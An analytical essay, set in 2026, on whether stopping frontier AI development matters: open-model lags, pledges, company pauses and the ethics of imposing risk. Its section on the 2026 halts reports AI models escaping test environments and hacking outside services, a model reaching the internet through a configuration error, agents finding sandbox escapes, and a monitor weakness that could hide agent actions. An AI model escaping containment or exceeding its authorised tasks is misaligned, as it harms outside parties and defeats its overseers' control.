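Most measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through the company that controls them, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 2026 the best closed models came from American companies and the best open ones from Chinese companies, so the gap between them is a rough measure of how far followers lag.

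Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many tests into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch found the most recent date when the best closed model wasn't significantly better than that day's best open model. On average, that date was four months earlier. This test was generous to open models, because they counted as having caught up unless the closed model was clearly ahead after allowing for measurement error. When the open model had to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

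The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind.

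Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later estimates, one for hacking and one for a test in which models interpret photographs of people assembling IKEA furniture.

| Who measured | Ability | Period | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many tests combined | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Many tests combined | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
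| AISI | Hacking | Models released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Models released by June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

These figures show no steady trend. They probably also understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, which developers can't tune their models for, and companies with closed models don't always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's index, a measured gap of four months would be an actual gap of nearly eight.

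AISI also warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

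If a leading company stopped, though, another closed developer would probably be the first to take its place, and the gaps between closed developers are smaller. Dario Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He was explaining how far a delay would set Anthropic back, so he had some reason to make the race sound close. But Epoch's scores support him. In spring 2026, leading models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored about 159, 157, 156 and 155, with overlapping margins of error.

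So the replacement claim looks strong for any one of these companies. If Anthropic had closed in April 2026, somebody else would have offered a model about as capable within months, if they didn't already, though those few months might still matter.

### What a follower would do without a leader

We can't tell from the lags how fast the followers would progress by themselves. A developer that relies on the leader's work may stay the same distance behind while the leader advances, but slow down if the leader stops. Followers read the leader's published research, hire its staff, and learn from its products which approaches are worth paying for. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than the leading American models.

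Followers also seem to need much less computing power. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. Kimi scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5 came out. Some of the saving must come from general improvements in method, and some probably comes from copying. Knowing the proportions would be useful, because only the copying depends on having a leader.

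Suppose, with invented numbers, that a follower is six months behind the leader and would progress half as fast without anyone to copy. If the leader carries on, it reaches some dangerous capability in two years. If the leader stops today, the follower takes six months to catch up and then four years to cover the ground the leader would have covered in two, so the capability arrives in four and a half years. Stopping the leader therefore delays the capability by two and a half years, although the measured lag was only six months. If the follower could keep up its full speed alone, the delay would be just six months.

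Leading companies can deprive followers of new work to copy only if they all stop. If one of four leading companies stops, the followers can copy the other three. The measured lag between leaders and followers is therefore a fair guide to how much delay one company can cause by stopping, but it may greatly underestimate the delay all the leaders could cause by stopping together.

On the other hand, a leader that halted could help its rivals. A follower may be short of chips rather than ideas, and could buy the chips that the leader stopped buying. Some of the leader's staff would probably take jobs with rivals too. A halt that included limits on chips would avoid at least the first problem.

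### A few suppliers

Leaders and followers depend on many of the same suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train leading models. Google designs its own, but both Nvidia and Google rely on TSMC in Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. TSMC needs ASML's machines to make them. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the fast memory these chips use. The United States has used this dependence against China since October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It has changed the rules several times since.

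So the claim that "someone else will build it" depends on a handful of suppliers continuing to sell. They have little reason to stop unless governments make them. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed with the 2026 calls for a slowdown, and fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his company, as UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* points out.

Limits on chips would probably do more to stop a developer from surpassing the best existing models than to stop others from matching them. That is a serious weakness if the existing models are already dangerous. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3, an open model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. AISI notes that once a developer has released an open model, nobody can withdraw the copies or stop people from removing its safeguards.

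### Letters and pledges

Anthropic had held back once before 2023. In an interview in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said the company delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the new technology was. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, before the public could use Claude. The commercial race started without Anthropic, as the replacement claim predicts when one company waits alone.

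In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute made the first large attempt to get everyone to wait. In an open letter, it asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies wouldn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The companies didn't agree to pause, and governments didn't impose a moratorium. In May, Google announced that it was training a new model, Gemini.

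Nobody released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 during those six months, so anyone judging only by releases might have thought the letter had worked. Large models take many months to train and test, so a six-month pause would have looked like the ordinary gap between models and been nearly impossible to verify without inspections.

In October 2025 the institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The statement replaced the fixed period of the institute's earlier demand with conditions that might take decades to meet, or might never be met. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed it, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

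Anthropic had made a narrower promise in September 2023, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It removed that pledge in February 2026, when Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Since the leading companies are close together, that condition could excuse it from pausing most of the time. A company is most tempted to break such a promise when competition is fiercest, so a promise it can rewrite then is weak evidence that it would stop.

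In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They feared that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI would then advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and political ways of deliberately slowing this down, but they did not ask their employers to stop.

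The employees explained that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" progress. That is close to the first step of the inevitability argument, but they concluded instead that if competition keeps anyone from slowing down alone, somebody should make a joint slowdown possible. John Schulman, another signatory and the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the arrangements before the government got involved. Signing a statement is a much smaller sacrifice for an employee than resigning, so we can't infer from the number of signatures how many would refuse to work if no such arrangements appeared.

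### The halts of 2026

That same month, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI says that it immediately stopped some of the work in which its most advanced models could run code on its research computers. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries things and learns from the results.)

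Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives a second reason for the pause. OpenAI had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety rules. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller runs continued. In a September post, "Path to Astra", OpenAI said it had started the large run on 28 August.

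OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Even so, Pachocki described an "incredible feeling of urgency" to prepare for similar developments outside the company (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The company was holding back some of its own work but expected other developers to reach the same point.

Anthropic stopped some work that summer too. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured security tests. On 31 August it said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused reinforcement learning in its riskier training environments for several weeks.

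OpenAI's second halt was broader and shorter. In September one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They found several ways out, including a previously unknown flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. OpenAI repaired the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

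Outsiders had only a limited view of this work. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had examined OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

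Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests. Shelving a release doesn't stop a company from learning from the model or training the next one.

No accident prompted the longest halt with a stated length. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long, costly stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from enormous amounts of data. He said Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model and more confidence that it would behave as intended. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according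 to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Smaller-scale research continued, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei expected it to make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had listed its shares only 11 days earlier, and they rose 16% on the day of the announcement. A broker also began recommending them that day, and they joined a major share index, so nobody can say how much of the rise was related to the delay. But this is at least some evidence against the claim that shareholders would never tolerate one.

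### Whether accidents built support for stopping

Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne have argued that preventing small AI accidents might make a catastrophe more likely, because people who never see AI cause harm will not support a ban on advanced AI research. They suggest it might be better to let such accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban.

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that this is permissible, since it would expose people to serious harm for a ban that might never come or might prove unnecessary. They also doubt it would work. Companies can call a small accident a technical fault and fix it, while after a huge one it may be too late for a ban. A dangerous AI might also give no warning, because it might behave well until it was powerful enough not to need to.

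The ethical objection is much weaker against campaigners who try to prevent accidents and then cite those that happen anyway. Campaigners did roughly this in 2026. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. In November, protesters held a March Against AI Extinction in London, and Representative Yassamin Ansari called for both a pause and a ban, as Common Dreams reports. The incidents led companies to stop some work, and the Hugging Face attack was one of the reasons Amodei gave for slowing down.

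But the companies also did what Sterri and Skjelbred expected. OpenAI found faults, repaired them and was training again in less than two weeks. That may have been a good response to those faults, but OpenAI treated each escape as a containment problem rather than a reason to stop building the AI. By early December, no country was known to have banned advanced AI.

The effect of the accidents is also hard to separate from growing alarm at what AI could do. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already called in June for compulsory testing and for government power to block dangerous releases, mainly because of Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. Alexandr Wang's warning in November followed a claim, still unverified, that an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Well before any of the 2026 incidents,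 most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll wanted superhuman AI stopped or delayed. To measure what the accidents added, a pollster would need to ask similar people the same question before and after them.

Sterri and Skjelbred think that job losses would be a better way to build support for a ban. Companies can't easily dismiss mass unemployment as a fault, and unions can organise across borders. But they think workers would unite only if the losses came quickly, so they suggest that people who want a ban might first have to back faster automation. That would be very risky, because the money from automation would also pay for more powerful AI. They reply that investors won't fund dangerous models until earlier ones have made a profit, so the backlash would probably come before the dangerous models. The 2026 incidents are a reason to doubt this, since OpenAI's models broke out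 of their test environments before there was any mass unemployment.

### From separate halts to a joint one

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September. The first formal agreement after that was the White House accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. It is voluntary and concerns how companies supervise their models rather than how fast they develop them.

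Officials and signatories met on 3 December to set deadlines. The companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date. None of these commitments limits how fast a company can train its next model, but hiring outside auditors might be a step towards the inspections that a joint halt would need.

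After President Trump met President Xi in September, the American government also announced a continuing dialogue with China on superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents. These would be useful if the two countries ever wanted to agree on limits, but the announcement didn't include any.

On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its delay, Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger new model to help develop the next one. A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improved. They didn't say what role governments should have or what would happen to a company that exceeded the ceiling. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that the leading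 companies would write rules to suit themselves (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026).

AI companies may not be free to agree among themselves to slow down, because courts might treat them as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. This obstacle is unusual because governments could remove it fairly easily, by passing a law that permits such an agreement or makes the slowdown compulsory. Until they do, executives who say that the companies can't coordinate may be right, but because of competition law rather than the technology itself.

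By early December 2026 no joint halt had followed. Individual companies had paused some of their work, and each decided for itself when to resume. Fudan University describes a report arguing that separate pauses achieve much less than a pause synchronised across several countries with effective checks.

The halts with a known length were also short compared with the lags. One of OpenAI's lasted two weeks and the other 11 days, and Anthropic's is due to last at least six weeks. Six weeks is less than half of the four months by which open models trailed on Epoch's more generous measure. So a company can stop for that long and stay ahead of the open models, although an American rival might overtake it. These cases disprove the claim that a company facing competition can never stop, but they don't show whether a company would stop for long enough to lose its place.

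The lack of a joint halt also doesn't prove that one is impossible. The largest companies had endorsed a slower pace less than three months earlier, and governments usually take years to negotiate arms agreements. Anthropic may soon face a harder test, because Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's security by January, and a rival may have released a stronger model by then.

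## The "why not?" defence and who must justify the risk

When OpenAI resumed training in October, it told the public which faults it had repaired. According to the "why not?" defence, it didn't have to, because its critics were the ones who should have had to show why training must not resume. Whether that is fair depends on the reason for putting the burden of proof on the critics.

### The case for a green light

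The fullest defence of permissionless innovation is Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). It puts the burden of justification on anyone who wants to restrict a technology in advance, mainly because nobody can see the benefits that a restriction prevents. Thierer's example is the early internet. The American government prohibited commercial use of it until 1989, and MIT warned students in a 1982 handbook that sending commercial email over its forerunner, the ARPANET, was "both anti-social and illegal". The officials responsible presumably meant well, but they couldn't have imagined search engines or online shops, so they didn't know what their rule was preventing.

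Thierer also argues that people learn to make things safe by trying them. He follows the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who pointed out that if people may act only when they know the outcome, they can't act at all, and old dangers they might have removed will go on hurting people. In remarks quoted in Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer says that strict precaution would have banned planes, trains and cars, which became safer only because people kept building them and learning from the failures.

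The transhumanist philosopher Max More proposed a "proactionary principle" as an alternative to the precautionary principle. He starts from people's freedom to innovate and asks anyone who proposes a restriction to account for all the harm it would do, including lost opportunities. He also wants people to judge risks by the available science rather than by popular fears, and to choose measures in proportion to how likely and how large the harm is. If the best evidence put the chance of AI causing human extinction at even 1%, a proportionate measure could be very strict, so someone could accept More's principle and still support a ban.

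An article in the magazine Persuasion applies this kind of argument to AI, in reply to Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty to ban superintelligence. The writer grants that somebody could use AI to design a deadly virus, but points out that others could use the same AI to develop vaccines quickly, perhaps even one that works against every such virus. AI might also help prevent other disasters, such as a collapse of the food supply.

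A ban would therefore have a real downside, which its supporters should acknowledge. But the vaccine example doesn't show that this downside outweighs the danger. An attacker needs only one virus to work, whereas defenders have to notice it, make billions of vaccine doses and persuade people to take them. And if Sharpe is right about what AI tools can do, people could still develop vaccines under a ban on superintelligence. The writer also wants independent experts to "monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful systems. Developers of those systems would then need permission, so even this opponent of a ban has given up permissionless innovation for the systems people fear most.

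Like Collingridge's advice, Thierer's trial and error works only when people survive the mistakes. Nobody would be left to look back on an invention that killed everyone, so the absence of one from our history doesn't show that such an invention is impossible. Our history does include asbestos and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, which companies sold for decades before most people understood the harm.

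In 2014 Thierer wanted officials to wait for "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothetical, harm". If the harm is human extinction, nobody could ever produce that evidence. He has also put the point more mildly. In an interview with Jared Meyer of the Manhattan Institute, he gave new drugs as an example of something that might do serious harm. In a passage from his 2020 book, reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), he would let innovators proceed "unless we can agree that a compelling reason exists" to stop them. This standard allows people to act before the harm happens, but it is unclear who has to agree. If the developers do, they can block any restriction by disagreeing.

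### Curiosity and the slide from "can" to "ought"

Some scientists have given a much weaker reason for going ahead. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, told a security hearing in 1954 that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it works. He was explaining why he had stopped opposing work on the hydrogen bomb once a better design appeared. Geoffrey Hinton used to paraphrase this remark when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, but the *New York Times* reported in 2023 that he no longer did.

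Curiosity is a good reason to do something harmless, but it doesn't justify putting other people in danger. A chemist who is curious about explosives isn't entitled to test them in a block of flats. Yet curiosity is why people do some dangerous research, as Rotblat found when he asked his colleagues at Los Alamos why they stayed.

The planner Hasan Ozbekhan described a related mistake in a 1968 essay, "The Triumph of Technology: 'Can' Implies 'Ought'". Philosophers commonly hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Ozbekhan thought that technological societies had reversed this and begun to treat being able to do something as a reason to do it. Hardly anyone would defend that principle openly, since it would also give people a reason to poison reservoirs. It is easier to adopt it without noticing, for example when a company explains at length that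 superintelligence is now within reach but never says why it would be worth the risk. Dotson attributed this mistake to technological determinists rather than to people like Thierer, but a developer who just asks "why not?" may well be making it too.

### Who carries the burden elsewhere

Thierer compares innovators to defendants, who are innocent until proven guilty. Courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution partly because the state wants to use force against someone. A ban on AI also relies on force, so a government that wants one should justify it. But Thierer also warns against turning every sound ethical principle into a law. By the same reasoning, the lack of a law against something doesn't make it ethical. A developer could be legally free to build advanced AI and still owe a justification to the people she endangers.

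Courts also put burdens on people who create unusual dangers. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into old mine shafts and flooded his neighbour's coal mine. The neighbour won without proving that the mill owner had been careless, because anyone who keeps something on his land that is likely to do damage if it escapes does so at his own risk. An AI company that trains a system it might not be able to contain is in a similar position, except that it may be unable to pay for the damage afterwards, as the mill owner could.

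Who should bear the burden of proof also depends partly on who has the evidence. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell out of a warehouse window in Liverpool and hit a man walking past. He couldn't know what had happened upstairs, so the court presumed that somebody had been careless and left it to the warehouse owner to show otherwise. AI companies similarly know far more than the public about their unreleased models, their security and their accidents. But nobody, including the companies, yet knows whether a future superintelligence would be safe. The companies' greater knowledge is therefore a clearer reason to make them share evidence and answer questions than to make them prove that nothing can go wrong.

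People who stand to gain from a decision often have to do more to defend it. A trustee who buys property from the person he is supposed to protect, for example, must be able to show that the deal was fair. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argues that AI developers have an obvious conflict of interest when they judge the danger of their own work, because their salaries, reputations and stock options depend on that work. He compares them to tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. Some critics also gain grants, book sales and attention from alarm about AI, but they aren't asking anyone to trust them with a dangerous machine. The best response to both sides' interests is to have independent people check the evidence.

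The burden of proof may also depend on which mistake would be worse. The English judge William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only if it is more than 10/11 (about 91%) sure of guilt.

The same arithmetic works for AI. Let *L* be what people lose if they build an AI that turns out to be catastrophic, and *B* the benefit they miss if they hold back from one that would have been safe. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, building has the better expected result when

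(1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*, which simplifies to *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

If the catastrophe (*L*) would be 99 times as bad as missing the benefits (*B*), people should build only if the risk is below 1%. If the two would be equally bad, they should accept a risk of up to 50%. So this test favours the critics only if *L* is much larger than *B*, and defenders of AI can dispute that it is.

They have to establish the benefits as well as dispute the danger. Klotz doubts that general intelligence is as valuable as AI researchers assume, and notes that horseshoe crabs have survived for over 450 million years without it, while our species is only about 300,000 years old. That is a fair point about the survival of species, but most people care about more than survival. An AI system that cured cancer would be valuable even if intelligence did little to help a species last.

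### Risking other people's lives

*B* and *L* are totals of everyone's gains and losses, so they don't show whether the people exposed to the risk have agreed to it. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks this is a serious omission. In 2003 he proposed that everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to danger by others, but that the right has exceptions, since otherwise even lighting a stove would be forbidden. In his view, exposing people to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits them.

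This answers a common objection well. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that we endanger other people whenever we drive to work, so nobody can oppose AI just because it risks lives. He adds that anyone who argues about how much risk is too much has become a consequentialist.

Most people who face danger from drivers also drive, take buses or have things delivered, and they have a say in the speed limit. The risk from each driver is also tiny. Americans suffer a little over one road death for every 100 million miles they drive, so a ten-mile trip to work has roughly a one in eight million chance of killing somebody, who may well be the driver. A 10% chance of human extinction is about 800,000 times as high, and extinction would kill eight billion people. In expected deaths, that risk equals more than 600 years of road accidents worldwide.

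A farmer in Malawi faces the same risk of extinction from advanced AI as a shareholder in San Francisco, but the farmer has no vote in the United States, no shares, and no way to opt out. Advanced AI could still work to her advantage if it cured malaria and the cure reached her. Hansson's test doesn't rule out building advanced AI, but developers would have to show that people like her will share the benefits.

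Decker's last point is mistaken. Someone can care about the size of a risk without adding up everybody's gains and losses. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, for example, holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Under this view, called contractualism, we compare individuals' objections one person at a time, so giving a large number of people slightly better phones can't justify one person's death.

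Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. Johann Frick argues that we should usually look at each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky. On this view, a vaccine that rarely kills can be acceptable because it improves every child's chance of survival. Other contractualists give more weight to the complaint of whoever actually dies. On Frick's approach, a developer could perhaps justify advanced AI to each of us if it improved each of our prospects enough. But she would have to make that case separately to the sick, the healthy, the old and the young, because improving people's prospects on average wouldn't be enough.

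The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to superintelligence even if it never harms anyone. He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices as he pleases, whether or not he ever does, so even a slave with a kind master isn't free. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that a well-treated pet isn't free either. People could live safely under a friendly superintelligence only as long as it stayed friendly, because they couldn't resist it if it changed.

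This answers "why not?" without any estimate of the chance of disaster, so better safety research alone wouldn't defeat it. But it assumes that people couldn't check or switch off a superintelligence. If they could, it wouldn't dominate them. Many people also accept some dependence in return for something they badly need, and a woman dying of cancer might reasonably prefer to live as a healthy pet than to die. Sparrow allows that people might sometimes have good reason to agree to such a bargain, but he thinks they should at least know that they are making one.

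### How much risk economic growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones tries to calculate how much extinction risk people should accept in return for becoming richer. He supposes that AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year while it runs, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everybody. He also assumes that people can stop using it at any time and keep what they have gained. He says he made up the 1% to show how the trade-off works.

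The answer depends on how much extra wellbeing, or utility, people get from extra money. Let *c* be consumption per person, with today's American average counted as 1. Jones sets the utility of being dead at 0. He then matches the model to the value Americans seem to put on a year of life, about $250,000, or roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. Two of his utility functions are

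*u*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c* and *u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*.

Both utility functions give a utility of 6 today. In the first, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds about 0.7, however rich people already are. In the second, the first doubling adds 0.5 and the next adds 0.25, and no amount of money can raise utility above 7. Someone 55 times as rich as today's average American has a utility of 10 in the first and 6.98 in the second.

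People should keep running the AI as long as another year of growth is worth more than the added risk of death. With 10% growth and a 1% risk each year, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. With log utility, they reach that point after 40 years, when they are 55 times as rich and have run a 33% risk of extinction. With the second function, they reach it after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the risk is 2% a year, they should never start in either case, because a year of life is already worth too much.

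Jones also considers a single gamble. Depending on the version, success means that AI permanently raises growth from the usual 2% to 10%, or that it makes everyone infinitely rich at once. In some versions, AI also halves the death rate, which raises the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction worth taking. His parameter γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value. At γ = 1 utility is logarithmic, and γ = 2 gives the second function above.

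| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1%, because it raises utility from 6 to 7 and ordinary growth would eventually bring people much of that gain anyway. At γ = 1 (log utility), people should accept any risk short of certain death in return for infinite wealth. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is a good reason to distrust log utility here, though nobody knows the right value of γ for such enormous changes.

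Longer lives make much more difference than money because extra years don't lose value the way extra money does. An extra year of life directly offsets a lost one. If Jones gives future years more weight, the highest acceptable risk for infinite wealth at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% without longer lives but rises from 30% to 91% with them. Lower death rates in this version also make the population grow faster for ever, which seems a suspicious reason to risk everyone's life. Jones replies with a simpler example. If the number of births stays fixed and lifespans double, a utilitarian would still accept a 50% risk.

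Jones leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. He also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as equal to 10% of the population certainly dying. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and they would want lower limits on risk than his.

### Counting the years of people now alive

Bostrom (2026) bases his case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mainly on longer lives. He thinks building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette, as critics often describe it, and more like risky surgery for a fatal disease, because without it everyone now alive will die anyway. Decker similarly calls extinction "the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen".

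Bostrom's simplest calculation starts from the average person's remaining life expectancy, about 40 years. If superintelligence kept everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching it now rather than never increases life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. In the earlier formula, *L* is the 40 years people could lose and *B* the 1,360 they could gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

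The 97% limit also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. In some of his models, Bostrom discounts future years by 3% a year. With that discount, the limit in the simple choice between now and never falls to about 44%, unless life gets better as well as longer.

Bostrom then asks how long people should wait while researchers make the system safer. The average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any year of waiting, so waiting makes sense only while each year of research removes roughly that much risk. Suppose research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. If the risk starts at 10%, the first year removes one percentage point, and on Bostrom's formula it is better to launch at once. If it starts at 20%, people should wait about eight months, and if it starts at 50%, about nine years. If research halved the risk every year, people should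 wait about 19 months even if the risk started at 10%.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers first have a system capable of AGI, because they can then test the system itself. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that point quickly and then be ready to pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He acknowledges that close competition makes it hard for the leading developer to pause alone. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret or military projects, or turn into a permanent ban.

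His choice of whose lives to count matters more than any of these details. He considers only people who are alive now, so the loss of future generations matters only to the extent that living people care about it. By this reasoning, people in 1800 should have accepted an even higher risk if offered the same bargain, because they had fewer years left to lose. If they had been unlucky, none of us would exist. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom considered future generations too, and argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. He deliberately leaves that view out of the new paper, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

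Averages can also hide who is harmed. An AI that was certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Few people would call that acceptable, and a contractualist would ask how anyone could justify it to the 96% who would die.

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and should generally want superintelligence sooner. Not all of them agree. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He may put the risk much higher than Bostrom's models require, or care more about what happens to other people. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) concludes that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people should be willing to gamble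 more. A founder who mainly wants to live for ever may therefore choose an earlier date than would be best for everyone else.

A surgeon also needs the patient's consent, even for a life-saving operation. Decker thinks that everyone alive would accept some risk of death in return for immortality. Perhaps many would, but nobody has asked them. The Future of Life Institute's poll, in which most Americans wanted superhuman AI stopped or delayed, didn't mention the prospect of living 1,400 years. Pollsters could get a better answer by describing both the risk and the reward and asking people how long they would be willing to wait.

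### What counts as an answer

"Why not?" is a fair question to ask someone who objects to a new technology without giving a reason. If he can offer only vague unease, the developer can reasonably carry on. But a researcher who believes her work has a one in ten chance of killing a great many people can't defend it by asking "why not?", because she already knows a very good reason not to do it. She might still be right to continue if she has a better reason to do so.

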